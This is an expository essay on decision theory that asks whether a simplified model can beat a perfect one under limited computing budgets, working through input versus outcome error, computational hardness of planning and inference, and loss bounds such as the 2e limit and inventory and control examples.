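# Can a simplified model lead to better decisions than a perfect one? Error in the model and error in the outcome

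## What is the claim, and what are input error and outcome error?

In the theory of rational choice, a model is a description of a situation from which a decision-maker can work out the results of possible actions. Street maps, spreadsheets of a company's costs and the equations behind a weather forecast are all models in this sense. Almost every model leaves things out. Work in economics, computer science and statistics supports the claim that someone with limited time, memory or data can reach a better decision by using a simplified model than by using a perfectly accurate one. This sounds paradoxical mainly because "error" can mean either how far the model departs from the truth or how much the decision-maker loses by relying on it.

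### Models and abstractions

*Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, an essay on reasoners who are part of the world they reason about, uses a street map of New York as an example. The map omits street widths, potholes, water mains and building facades, but people can still use it to reliably answer many questions about distances and which places connect. It has to omit something, because a sheet of paper can't hold every atom in the streets. A perfect model would represent the situation without error, whether or not anyone could solve it, meaning use it to calculate the best action. For a driver crossing Manhattan, it would have to include the timing of every traffic light and the plans of every other driver. Nobody has such a model of a city, but people do have one of a card game, because the written rules describe the game exactly.

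An abstraction is a simplified model. It is lossless if its best action is always best in the full model too, and lossy if it discards or merges details that could affect the choice. Leaving building facades off the driver's map is lossless, because facades don't affect which route is fastest. Treating eight in the morning and noon as the same hour is lossy, because rush-hour traffic might change the fastest route.

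Sandholm and Singh, in *Lossy Stochastic Game Abstraction with Bounds*, make the same distinction for games. An abstraction is lossless when an equilibrium of the small game (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) is an exact equilibrium of the original. They explain that a game may need abstracting because it is too large to solve, too complex even to write down without simplifying, or of a type for which no solution method exists. The interesting cases are mostly lossy, for two reasons. Sandholm and Singh point out that for real games such as Texas Hold'em poker, lossless abstraction left a game that was still too large. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) adds that finding an exact abstraction often requires solving for the best behavior first, which defeats the purpose.

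Much of the evidence concerns sequences of choices, which researchers usually model as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of the next state, given the present state and the action taken. For the driver, a state is a junction together with the hour and the traffic, an action is a turn, and the reward is the number of minutes lost, counted as a negative. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, which here means a turn for every junction in all conditions. In *Sample-Based Tree Search with Fixed and Adaptive State Abstractions*, Hostetler, Fern and Dietterich (2017) define the value of a policy as the expected sum of the rewards that follow from it, with later rewards possibly counting for less. In their setting, an abstraction merges states into groups, and the planner must take the same action throughout a group. They call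 an abstraction "sound" when the best policy for the merged problem is also optimal in the original, which is the lossless case. Soundness requires only that the merged model lead to the right actions, not that its values be correct, so even a lossless model can be a poor predictor.

The last term, the budget, is the computation, time, memory or data available before the decision must be made. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, shows why the budget matters. Deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of an oncoming car is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

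### Two errors, one table

Input error is how far the model, or its predictions, departs from the truth. Some authors call it representational error. Outcome error, which much of the literature calls regret, is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best available one. (Statisticians also say "input error" when they mean faulty measurements, such as a miscalibrated thermometer. That is a different idea, and a model can have a large input error in the present sense even if every measurement behind it is exact.)

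Suppose a decision-maker must use one of two models to choose among three actions whose true values are 10, 8 and 3.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Total input error | Action chosen | Outcome error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 8 | 3 | – | Action 1 | 0 |
| Model A | 9 | 9.5 | 3 | 2.5 | Action 2 | 2 |
| Model B | 20 | 14 | 0 | 19 | Action 1 | 0 |

The total input error is the sum of the distances between prediction and truth, which is 1 + 1.5 + 0 = 2.5 for Model A and 10 + 6 + 3 = 19 for Model B. Squaring the distances, as statisticians usually do, widens the gap to 3.25 for Model A and 145 for Model B. But the person who trusts Model A picks Action 2 and loses 2, while the person who trusts Model B picks Action 1 and loses nothing.

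The decision depends on the order of the top two actions. The action gap, the difference in true value between the best action and the next best, is 2. Model A's estimate is 1 too low for Action 1 and 1.5 too high for Action 2, which is enough to close the gap and reverse the order. Model B's estimates are both much too high, but the error is larger for the better action, so the order stays correct. If Model A had instead predicted 6.5 for Action 2, which is 1.5 too low, its total error would still be 2.5, but the choice would be correct. The total therefore doesn't show the decision-relevant error, which is the part of the input error that can change which action looks best.

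Which part that is depends on the options, so Model B could be good enough for the original choice without being a good model in general. If we add a fourth action, a sure payment of 15 that both models value correctly, someone using Model B turns it down for an action that the model values at 20 but is really worth 10, and so loses 5. Someone using Model A takes the payment and loses nothing.

Researchers make the same distinction in "predict-then-optimize" problems, where one program forecasts quantities such as costs or demand and another computes the best plan from the forecast. *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods* (2025) defines regret in this way, by judging the plan computed from the predicted inputs under the true inputs and comparing it with the plan that someone who knew the true inputs would have made. The survey *Decision-Focused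 Learning* (2023) states that minimizing prediction error is not in general the same as minimizing decision error. However, *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) notes that when costs enter the problem linearly, reducing the mean squared error of the forecasts can be consistent with reducing expected regret. Its own method removes the parts of the prediction error that don't affect the decision. The table therefore proves that the two errors can differ, but how often they do is an empirical question.

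Whether Model B is "less accurate" seems to depend on which questions it is used to answer. The essay *More accurate models can be worse* describes a hungry tourist whose city map has been swapped for a thick book listing the home of every resident. The book contains far more correct information about the city but doesn't help the tourist find lunch. One commenter replied that accuracy means nothing until someone specifies the questions, and that the book does badly on the tourist's questions. By that standard, Model B is not less accurate in any sense that matters. The distinction between input error and outcome error is still useful, because people usually have to build or train a model before they know every question they will use it to answer. They therefore fall back on a general measure of accuracy, which gives no special weight to the information a particular user needs, such as where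 the restaurants are.

### The claim stated exactly

Write V(a) for the true value of an action a, and a(M, b) for the action that a decision-maker reaches by working on model M with budget b. Let P be the perfect model and S a simplified, less accurate one. The claim is that for some budgets there is an S such that

V(a(S, b)) > V(a(P, b)).

The claim is about what can happen at a given budget. It does not imply that simple models are generally better or that accuracy is harmful in itself.

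It also cannot happen to someone who has the perfect model and can solve it fully. A full solution of P gives the true value of every action, so the decision-maker picks the highest, and a simplified model can at best tie. "Value" here means expected value, since a guess can always turn out better by luck. The argument also assumes that the value of an action does not depend on which model the decision-maker holds. A comment on the tourist essay describes a case where it does, in which a blackmailer threatens only people who know the password to a vault. Knowing more is a disadvantage there because of how the blackmailer reacts, not because it makes anyone reason worse. Apart from such cases, the claim applies only to people who lack the perfect model or cannot solve it fully. The perfect model is often out of reach, and even those who have it, as poker players do, often cannot solve it in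 time.

Those limits enter through a split of the outcome error into two parts. Let a* be the truly best action and s the action that a full solution of S would recommend. Then

V(a*) − V(a(S, b)) = [V(a*) − V(s)] + [V(s) − V(a(S, b))].

The first bracket is the loss due to the abstraction, which remains however long the calculation runs. The second is the solution error, which comes from stopping before finding the model's best action. It can be negative if an unfinished calculation on a bad model happens to stop at a good action. For the perfect model, the first bracket is zero, so the whole outcome error is solution error. The simplified model leads to a better decision exactly when its two brackets add up to less than the perfect model's solution error.

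For example, suppose evaluating one of the three actions in the table takes an hour with the perfect model and a minute with Model A or B, and the decision is due in two hours. With the perfect model, the decision-maker has time to evaluate only Actions 3 and 2, and chooses Action 2, the better of them. The loss is 2, all of it solution error. With Model B, the decision-maker evaluates all three actions in three minutes and chooses Action 1, with no loss. Model A also takes three minutes but leads to a loss of 2, the same as the perfect model, all of it due to the abstraction. With a third hour, the decision-maker could finish evaluating the actions with the perfect model, which would then do as well as Model B and better than Model A.

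Hostetler and colleagues separate the same two sources in their analysis of tree search, a planning method in which a program samples possible futures branching out from the present state. Their limit on the regret has some terms for merging states and others for sampling only a finite number of futures and cutting each one off at a fixed depth. In an earlier paper, *Progressive Abstraction Refinement for Sparse Sampling* (2015), Hostetler, Fern and Dietterich made almost the same claim, that coarse and unsound abstractions often outperform sound ones when planning time is limited.

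Machine learning divides error in a similar way but adds a third term. *A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) divides the excess error that a learning program has within an allotted time into approximation error (how far the best permitted function is from the best possible one), estimation error (the effect of fitting a finite sample instead of the whole population) and optimization error (the effect of stopping short of the best fit). Theorists still use this division, and Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) organize their review of the field, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, around it. Approximation error corresponds to the loss due to the abstraction, and optimization error to solution error. The two-part split has no estimation error as long as the decision-maker knows the numbers in the model. If those numbers have to be estimated from data, estimation error appears, and even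 a model of exactly the right form can mislead, however much computing time is available.

### Simon's two ways of being satisfied

The economist Herbert Simon described the choice between the two kinds of loss long before most of this work. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) argued that management scientists have two ways to "satisfice", which means to stop at an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. They can simplify the world until they can compute an optimum for it, or they can keep more of the world's real properties in the model and settle for a satisfactory solution. The first approach accepts a loss from the abstraction to remove the solution error, while the second accepts some solution error to reduce the loss from the abstraction. "Neither approach, in general, dominates the other," Simon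 said, and both had continued to exist side by side.

Simon's example came from work with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth on production planning. A factory faces fluctuating demand that nobody can forecast exactly. It can follow demand by changing its output and workforce, which is expensive, or keep both steady and hold a buffer of stock, which also costs money. Finding the best balance month after month is a dynamic programming problem, in which each decision must allow for all the later ones. Simon called the computational burden of such problems "formidable and often intolerable".

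The solution was to assume that every cost is quadratic, meaning that it grows with the square of the distance from some ideal level. Because the slope of a quadratic function is a straight line, the conditions for the cheapest plan become a set of linear equations, and the best output and workforce are weighted sums of quantities such as present stock, present workforce and forecast sales. Uncertainty also becomes easy to handle, because the linear rule uses only the expected level of future sales and the planner can ignore the rest of the probability distribution. Simon acknowledged that real costs are not quadratic. He considered the rule optimal for the simplified world and "at best" satisfactory for the real one.

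Simon did not treat the lack of realism as a merit either. In the same lecture, he criticized Milton Friedman's defense of unrealistic assumptions in economics. Friedman had used the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance, as an example. Simon replied that the law is worth using where it gives a good approximation, and that it does not describe reality badly under those conditions. He also expected the recommendations of decision theory to change as computers grew more powerful, which would make sense if the right amount of simplification depends on how much computing power is available.

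*A Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment Scheduling*, the original paper on the method, set a fair test of whether new methods outperform the existing ones after fully accounting for the cost of obtaining the optimal decisions. A later study, *Sensitivity Analysis of Cost Coefficient Estimates*, traced input error through to outcome error for the same paint factory. It calculated how far a one per cent error in each cost figure would shift the first period's decisions, and how much money that shift would lose.

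The rule looked less impressive when compared with ordinary management. *An Appraisal of the Empirical Performance of the Linear Decision Rule* found that, more than twenty years after the rule was published, no company was reported to be using it. The appraisal also reexamined the paint company's figures and found that a single adjustment to the level of buffer stock would have produced virtually all of the saving credited to the rule. It allowed that the rule might save much more elsewhere, but the published results did not show this. Simon's example clearly shows a simplification making an intractable problem solvable, but it is rather weak evidence that the solution was worth having. The figures compare the rule with the company's existing practice, not with a rough solution to a more realistic model, so they don't show which of Simon's two routes would have served the factory better.

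## Why can the perfect model not simply be computed, and is approximating it any easier?

Someone who has 10 possible actions and must make 50 decisions in a row can choose among 10⁵⁰ sequences of actions. A computer that checked a billion billion sequences every second would need about 10³² seconds, more than 200 trillion times the age of the universe. When events are uncertain, a fixed sequence isn't enough, because a good plan has to include a response to each thing that might happen. If two things can happen after each action, a complete plan covers about 10¹⁵ situations. With 10 choices in each, the number of possible plans is a 1 followed by about 10¹⁵ zeros.

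### Where the work comes from

In a Markov decision process whose state is always visible, a program can work backward instead of checking plans one by one. It finds the best final action for each state, uses the resulting values to find the best second-to-last action, and continues to the start. With 1,000 states, that takes 50 × 1,000 × 10 = 500,000 evaluations of an action, which a laptop can finish in seconds. This method is called dynamic programming. Simon called its burden often intolerable, and that burden comes largely from the number of states.

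Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) explain in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of features used to describe them. Their example is an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. The robot's location and the laboratory's tidiness have five possible values each, and there are four yes-or-no features, such as whether someone is waiting for coffee. This gives 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. Thirty more yes-or-no features would give over 400 billion. They note that more detail often improves predictions but can also increase the computation needed to make a decision.

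A model can therefore be short and exact but still take an enormous amount of work to use. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) distinguishes the length of the shortest program that produces a result from the least work needed to produce it with a program of about that length. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but working out perfect play from them means searching an astronomically large tree of possible games.

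Planning is harder still when the decision-maker sees only part of the state. The office robot has to be in the mail room to tell whether mail has arrived. Its best action therefore depends on everything it has observed so far, or on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) cites earlier proofs that finding the best policy is intractable for most versions of the problem and undecidable for some with no final step. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

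Even forming the belief can take too long. Bayesian inference means revising probabilities in light of evidence, and programs often do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations of values. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) states that exact inference in these networks is intractable in general and credits the result to a 1990 paper by Gregory Cooper.

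Several of these results assume that P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Computer scientists usually count a polynomial-time method as fast. A fast method for any "NP-hard" problem would give a fast method for everything in NP, so NP-hardness rules out a fast method only if P differs from NP. Most computer scientists expect that it does, but the question was still unsolved on November 28, 2026, when The News International published *AI and P vs NP problem*. Five days earlier, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had published proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've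 been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that people had considered proving VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" to proving P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

### An agent inside the world it models

The essay *Embedded World-Models* makes a different argument, that an agent within its environment can't store an exact model of that environment. An agent with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ internal states. The world contains that memory and everything else, so it has more possible states than the agent can represent. An exact model would also have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself.

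One reader of the essay doubted that this was necessarily true and asked what it assumed. The count assumes that the world could be in any of its possible states. If the world is very regular, an exact description of it might be much shorter than the world itself, as a compressed file is shorter than the original, and could fit in the agent's memory. But the agent would still have to run the description to get predictions, and, as in Sunehag's distinction, a short program may need a lot of computation. Regularity can save some of that computation too. Sunehag mentions Hashlife, a method for simulating patterns of cells on a grid, which stores the future of each block it has computed and reuses the result whenever the block recurs.

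Another reader defended the essay with the Conant–Ashby theorem, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The reader inferred that an agent will choose suboptimal actions unless its model matches the world's structure exactly. That inference is too strong, because a lossless abstraction leaves things out and still gives the best action. The argument from size shows that an embedded agent has to simplify, but not that simplifying must make its actions worse.

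In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize part of this argument as theorems. The big world hypothesis is the idea that the world is bigger than any agent in it, so an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one. The paper's world is unlimited in size, can carry out any computation, and changes by the same local rule everywhere. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns black or white depending on its eight neighbors. The agent is a machine that occupies a finite part of such a world.

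From these assumptions, Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent's capacity is finite and that there are patterns of inputs and outputs it cannot produce. They also prove that, when the agent's inputs capture everything outside it that affects it, the agent is in the position of a decision-maker in a POMDP. Their best-known claim, that an agent does worse if it stops learning, also assumes that the agent's goal is "interactivity", which they define as having future behavior that is complex but predictable from past behavior. They call their case for this measure speculative. The theorems don't show that any particular decision requires the patterns an agent cannot produce, and they don't compare simple models with accurate ones.

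In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent without these limits, called AIXI. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Lewandowski and colleagues describe it as unconstrained but not computable. Computing the exact weights would require knowing what infinitely many programs eventually do, including whether they ever produce another output, and no general method can determine that.

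A scaled-down version of an ideal method may be useless. Manfred (2015), in *Limited agents need approximate induction*, illustrates this with a thought experiment about Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI relies. A supercomputer tries as many programs as it can, stops each one after a set time, and keeps those that exactly reproduce the past 50 years of stock prices. Manfred expects it to run out of time before finding a single useful program, because such programs are extremely rare. Methods that work in practice instead smooth the data, discard some of it as noise, and use models that fit imperfectly.

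### Approximation can be just as hard

The natural response is to keep the accurate model and accept a rough answer. One commenter on *Embedded World-Models* defended this approach with the example of chess. Nobody can search the whole game, but a program that searches a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning plays well. The essay's critic replied that being a shortened version of the ideal doesn't explain why the program plays well, and drew a comparison with series for π. Every such series converges to π, but after five terms the Leibniz series gives 3.34 and the Nilakantha series gives 3.14, so the accuracy of a short calculation depends on the particular series.

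Results on Bayesian inference make this objection much more serious. Many cognitive scientists had argued that the mind gets around intractable inference by approximating it. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue that this is mathematically unfounded as a general claim. They consider the problem of finding the most probable explanation, such as the combination of diseases that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. Finding the most probable combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest. It is even NP-hard to find a combination with a probability of at least q, for any q between 0 and 1, so the problem remains NP-hard even if a doctor will accept a probability of one per cent.

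Estimating a single probability is no easier once there is evidence to take into account. An answer of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller error in every network. Kwisthout points out that this holds even with only one piece of evidence and at most three direct influences on each variable. Without evidence, a program can quickly estimate a probability to within a fixed error by simulating the network many times and counting how often the event occurs.

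Lusena and colleagues prove similar results for planning. In the table below, a policy is near-best if its value is guaranteed to be within a fixed fraction or a fixed amount of the best possible value.

| Task | Result | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a probability from evidence in a Bayesian network, with error below 0.5 | No polynomial-time method works for every network | P ≠ NP |
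| Planning with partial observation and a fixed number of steps, using only the latest observation | No polynomial-time method guarantees a near-best policy | P ≠ NP |
| The same, using the whole history of observations | No polynomial-time method guarantees a near-best policy | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Planning with partial observation and no final step, using the latest observation and the time | No method at all guarantees a near-best policy | None |
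| Planning with full observation, when the problem comes as a compact list of features | No polynomial-time method guarantees a near-best policy | None |

PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. P ≠ PSPACE is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP, because it follows from P ≠ NP. Lusena and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't spend time trying to guarantee both speed and quality.

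Approximation is sometimes slower than an exact solution. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, considers an observer who has watched a shopper take a few steps and wants to predict the next one. In the observer's model, the shopper has several sub-goals, such as items to buy. The exact method goes through every combination of sub-goals, which means 1,000 combinations for three sub-goals with 10 possible values each. The approximate method, called rejection sampling, simulates shoppers until one takes exactly the steps observed. If those steps had a one-in-a-million chance, this takes a million simulations on average and yields only one guess at the next step, whereas the exact method yields the true probabilities.

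The comparison reverses with other numbers. Twelve sub-goals give a trillion combinations, while steps with a one-in-a-thousand chance take only about 1,000 simulations to match. The computation needed grows very quickly with the number of sub-goals for the exact method, and with how surprising the evidence is for sampling. Approximation helps if it avoids whatever makes the particular problem require so much computation.

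These hardness results all concern guarantees for every possible case. Lusena and colleagues stress that in many cases existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal. Kwisthout and colleagues also accept that approximate methods often do well in practice, which they explain by saying that the methods work on a subset of problems that were already tractable.

### What makes a problem easier

Kwisthout and colleagues propose keeping exactness, finding out which restrictions make a problem tractable, and asking whether the situations people face satisfy them. For Bayesian networks, the main restriction is on "tree-width", which measures how tangled the connections are. Suppose 50 yes-or-no variables form a chain, each depending only on the one before. They have about 10¹⁵ combinations of values, but a program can get an exact answer by passing the probabilities along the chain in 49 steps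 of four multiplications each, 196 in all.

Davis calls the features of a problem that cause the explosion its "source of intractability". Holding them fixed keeps the work manageable as the problem grows, so a useful abstraction has to reduce that source. Rounding every probability in a densely connected network to one decimal place discards a lot of information but saves almost no work, because the connections remain. Cutting connections until only a chain remains makes the calculation trivial. But unless the real variables form a chain, the program then computes an exact answer for the wrong model, which is the first of Simon's two options. Davis notes that variational methods in machine learning do this deliberately. They replace the true probability distribution with a simpler one, for instance by treating variables as independent when they aren't.

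Making the problem smaller can also be enough. The theorems describe how the work grows with the problem's size, and they don't rule out solving a small one. If the office robot's designers drop the 30 extra features, they are back to 400 states.

In partly observed problems, the restriction is often on memory. Lusena and colleagues mention a maze in which an optimal policy needs only one bit of memory. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) gives a planner that remembers only its most recent actions and observations, and proves that the resulting policy is close to optimal in "observable" problems, where observations reveal enough about the state. Quasipolynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical quasipolynomial formula gives about 10³⁰ steps and an exponential one about 10³⁰¹. This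 is a huge improvement, but 10³⁰ steps are still too many to carry out.

A restriction is also of little use if we can't tell whether it holds. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) show in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that measuring a problem's observability is itself NP-hard in the worst case. They propose a weaker condition, decodability, which still allows quasipolynomial planning and which a program can check in polynomial time.

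The hardness results also apply to abstraction. A fast procedure that simplified any POMDP, solved the simplified model, and always returned a near-optimal policy would itself be a fast approximation method with a guarantee. Under their assumptions, the theorems rule out such a method for the kinds of policy in the table. Some simplified model can still lead to a better decision than the perfect model at a given budget in many cases, but no efficient general procedure can always find one that gives a near-optimal policy. Any guarantee has to come from the structure of the particular problem.

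## How does an error in the model become an error in the outcome?

If a model's estimate of each action's value is off by at most e, someone who picks the action that looks best in the model loses at most 2e compared with the truly best action. This bound holds regardless of what the model leaves out or why it is wrong.

### A single choice

As before, V(a) is the true value of an action, a* is the best action and s is the model's choice. Write V̂(a) for the value that the model predicts. Then:

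1. V(a*) ≤ V̂(a*) + e, because the model underrates a* by at most e.
2. V̂(a*) ≤ V̂(s), because s looks at least as good as a* in the model.
3. V̂(s) ≤ V(s) + e, because the model overrates s by at most e.

Together these give V(a*) ≤ V(s) + 2e. The loss reaches 2e only if the model's estimate is too low by e for the best action and too high by e for the chosen one.

This bounds the loss due to the abstraction. If the calculation stops early, at an action whose estimated value in the model is d below the highest, the second line becomes V̂(a*) ≤ V̂(s) + d, and the total loss is at most 2e + d. If 2e + d is smaller than the loss from an unfinished calculation on the perfect model, the simplified model is certain to lead to a better decision.

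If the action gap is larger than 2e, the loss is zero, because any action except a* would lose more than the limit of 2e. With only two actions, the loss is either zero or the whole gap. Mistakes are easier to make when the gap is small, but they also do less harm. The worst case is a gap just under 2e, where a mistake is still possible and the loss is largest.

For Model A in the earlier table, the largest error was 1.5, so the limit is 3, and the actual loss was 2. For Model B, the largest error was 10, so the limit is 20, but the loss was zero. Model B's limit is so loose because it includes errors that can't affect the choice. Adding the same constant to every predicted value, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves their order unchanged. If we multiply Model B's predictions of 20, 14 and 0 by 0.35 and add 3, we get 10, 7.9 and 3, close to the true values of 10, 8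 and 3. The largest error is now 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.2. Choosing anything but the best action would lose at least 2, so the loss must be zero. No such adjustment can fix Model A's choice, because the model has the top two actions in the wrong order. We need the true values to find the right adjustment, so this explains why Model B worked but wouldn't help anyone pick it in advance.

A model can misstate the value of every option and still rank them correctly if it adds the same constant to each value or multiplies each by the same positive constant. A route planner that ignores a 20-minute queue at a bridge still ranks the routes correctly if they all cross that bridge, but it may not if one of them avoids it. Doubling every project's benefits while counting its costs correctly doesn't multiply every project's net value by the same constant. A project with benefits of 60 and costs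 of 100 loses 40, but with its benefits doubled it seems to gain 20.

A simplified model may get both the payoffs and the probabilities wrong. *Finite Approximations to Coherent Choice* (Troffaes, 2012) covers this case, even when the decision-maker isn't sure which probabilities to use. Suppose merging circumstances into groups changes an action's payoffs by at most a fraction ε of their range, and the errors in the groups' probabilities add up to at most δ. The action that looks best then falls short of the true best by at most 2(ε + δ(1 + 2ε)), as a fraction of the widest range of payoffs that any action has. If payoffs are off by 1% and probabilities by a total of 5%, the shortfall is at most about 12% of that range.

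A model may have to be very detailed to keep the error small for every action at once. To keep all payoffs accurate to within 10% of their range, Troffaes's construction may need 121 groups of circumstances for two actions and more than 200 million for eight, because the circumstances in a group must give nearly the same payoff under each action. A decision-maker who could first rule out six of the eight actions would need far fewer groups.

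### Flat optima and cliffs

Many decisions are about how much of something to buy, make or use. If the value changes smoothly with the quantity, the value curve is level at its peak, so choosing slightly too much or too little loses almost nothing. Near the peak, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best quantity, so doubling the error makes the loss about four times as large.

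A standard example is the order-size formula for inventories. In an exercise by Caplice, who teaches logistics at MIT, a company needs 2,000 widgets a year. Placing an order costs $500, and keeping a widget in stock for a year costs 25% of its $50 price, or $12.50. If the company orders q widgets at a time, it places 2,000/q orders a year and holds q/2 widgets on average, so its annual cost is

500 × 2,000/q + 12.50 × q/2.

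The cheapest order size, q*, is 400. At that size, ordering and holding cost $2,500 each. If each order is r times as large, the ordering cost becomes $2,500/r and the holding cost becomes $2,500r. The total cost divided by the minimum is therefore ½(r + 1/r), or ½(q/q* + q*/q) for an order of size q.

Suppose the company believes that demand is 4,000, twice the true level. The best order size is the square root of (2 × cost per order × demand ÷ holding cost per widget), so the company orders √2 times the best amount, or about 566 widgets. Its cost rises from $5,000 to about $5,303. An input error of 100% therefore leads to an outcome error of 6%. Overestimating demand by 10% would add only 0.1% to the cost, and by 20%, 0.4%.

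The square root, like the flat curve, reduces the effect of input errors on cost. *Sensitivity of the EOQ Model to Parameter Estimates* finds that when a planner guards against the worst case, the sensitivity of the cost grows only as the fourth root of the uncertainty in the inputs. For example, if the company knows only that demand is between 1,000 and 4,000, it can plan for 2,000. Its estimate will be wrong by at most a factor of two, and it will pay at most about 6% extra.

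This applies only to the costs in the formula. Caplice also lists shortage costs, which depend on when the company reorders as well as how much. If deliveries take two weeks, the company sells about 77 widgets while it waits. If it thinks demand is half its true level, it will reorder when it has 38 left and run out a week before the delivery arrives. That shortage could be expensive, even though the same forecast error adds little to the cost of ordering the wrong quantity.

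*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves a square law for a much wider class of problems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus random noise, and the costs are quadratic, as in Simon's factory. The controller estimates the weights from data and then acts as if the estimates were exact. If the estimation error is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times the square of the error. The error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so 100 times as much data reduces the error to a tenth and the limit on the extra cost to a hundredth.

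The condition that the error be small matters. A reactor's temperature, for example, may keep straying from its target. Each minute, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 unless an operator corrects it, and a random disturbance adds to it. If corrections carry no penalty, the best policy is to subtract 1.2 times the present deviation, which leaves only the newest disturbance. An operator who thinks the factor is 1.1 leaves a tenth of the old deviation in place, and the average squared deviation rises by 1%. An error of 0.2 raises it by 4%, an error of 0.5 by 33%, and an error of 0.9 by more than 400%. With an error of 1 or more, the average squared deviation grows without limit.

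The constant can also be huge. In one version of the theorem, it includes the fifteenth power of a number greater than 1 that reflects the size of the system's weights. If that number is 2, its fifteenth power is 32,768. The theorem shows how quickly the loss shrinks as the model improves, but it doesn't guarantee that the loss is small for a given model.

Mania and colleagues compare this approach with an earlier, more cautious controller that allows for errors in the estimates. The cautious controller tolerates larger errors, but its guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to the error, rather than to the error's square. Mania and colleagues conclude that caution matters when uncertainty is moderate, and that trusting the estimates is better once they are good enough.

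In some decisions, the outcome changes abruptly at a threshold, so a small error can do more harm than a large one. Suppose a truck weighs 10.5 tonnes, the driver thinks it weighs 9.9, and the bridge ahead can bear 10. The estimate is off by less than 6%, but the driver crosses and the bridge collapses. If the truck weighed 3 tonnes and the driver thought it weighed 6, the error would be 100%, but the truck would cross safely.

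The 2e limit still holds for the truck, because e is the error in value, not in weight. The driver expected crossing to save half an hour, but it destroyed a truck and a bridge, so e was enormous even though the weight was nearly right. Underestimating the weight can be disastrous, while overestimating it leads at worst to a needless detour, so a driver with an unreliable scale should turn back at 9.9 tonnes. Like the cautious controller, a safety margin causes small, frequent losses but avoids a large one.

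In *Robustness of Stochastic Optimal Control for Controlled Regime-Switching Diffusions with Incorrect Models*, Pradhan and Rathia (2025) study systems that fluctuate continuously but also jump between regimes, as some models of financial markets do. They prove that the loss vanishes as the approximate models converge to the true one, if the running costs are bounded and change continuously with the state, among other conditions. The bridge example doesn't meet the continuity condition, because the cost of driving onto the bridge jumps at 10 tonnes. They also show that a policy within ε of the best in the approximate model is within 3ε of the best in the true one. This resembles the 2e + d limit with e and d both equal to ε.

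A decision-maker who doesn't know the truth can still vary the model slightly and see whether the best action changes. This is one of the approaches Watson and Holmes (2016) review in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, where they point out that statisticians have little formal guidance on how a model's approximations affect decisions. Raising the estimate of the truck's weight by just over 1% reverses the decision to cross, which should worry the driver even without a better scale.

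### Repeated choices

A mistake that does little harm once can do a lot of harm if it recurs at every step. Much of the theory of repeated choice uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Suppose a decision-maker has an estimate of the value of every state that is wrong by at most e. At each step, the decision-maker picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the state that follows. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that the total loss, compared with the best policy, is at most

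2γe/(1 − γ).

The one-step argument applies to each choice in turn. If the decision-maker knows the immediate rewards exactly, the error in judging an action is at most γe, so one choice loses at most 2γe. The next choice can lose the same amount discounted by γ, the one after that the same amount discounted by γ², and so on. The total loss is at most 2γe(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals 2γe/(1 − γ).

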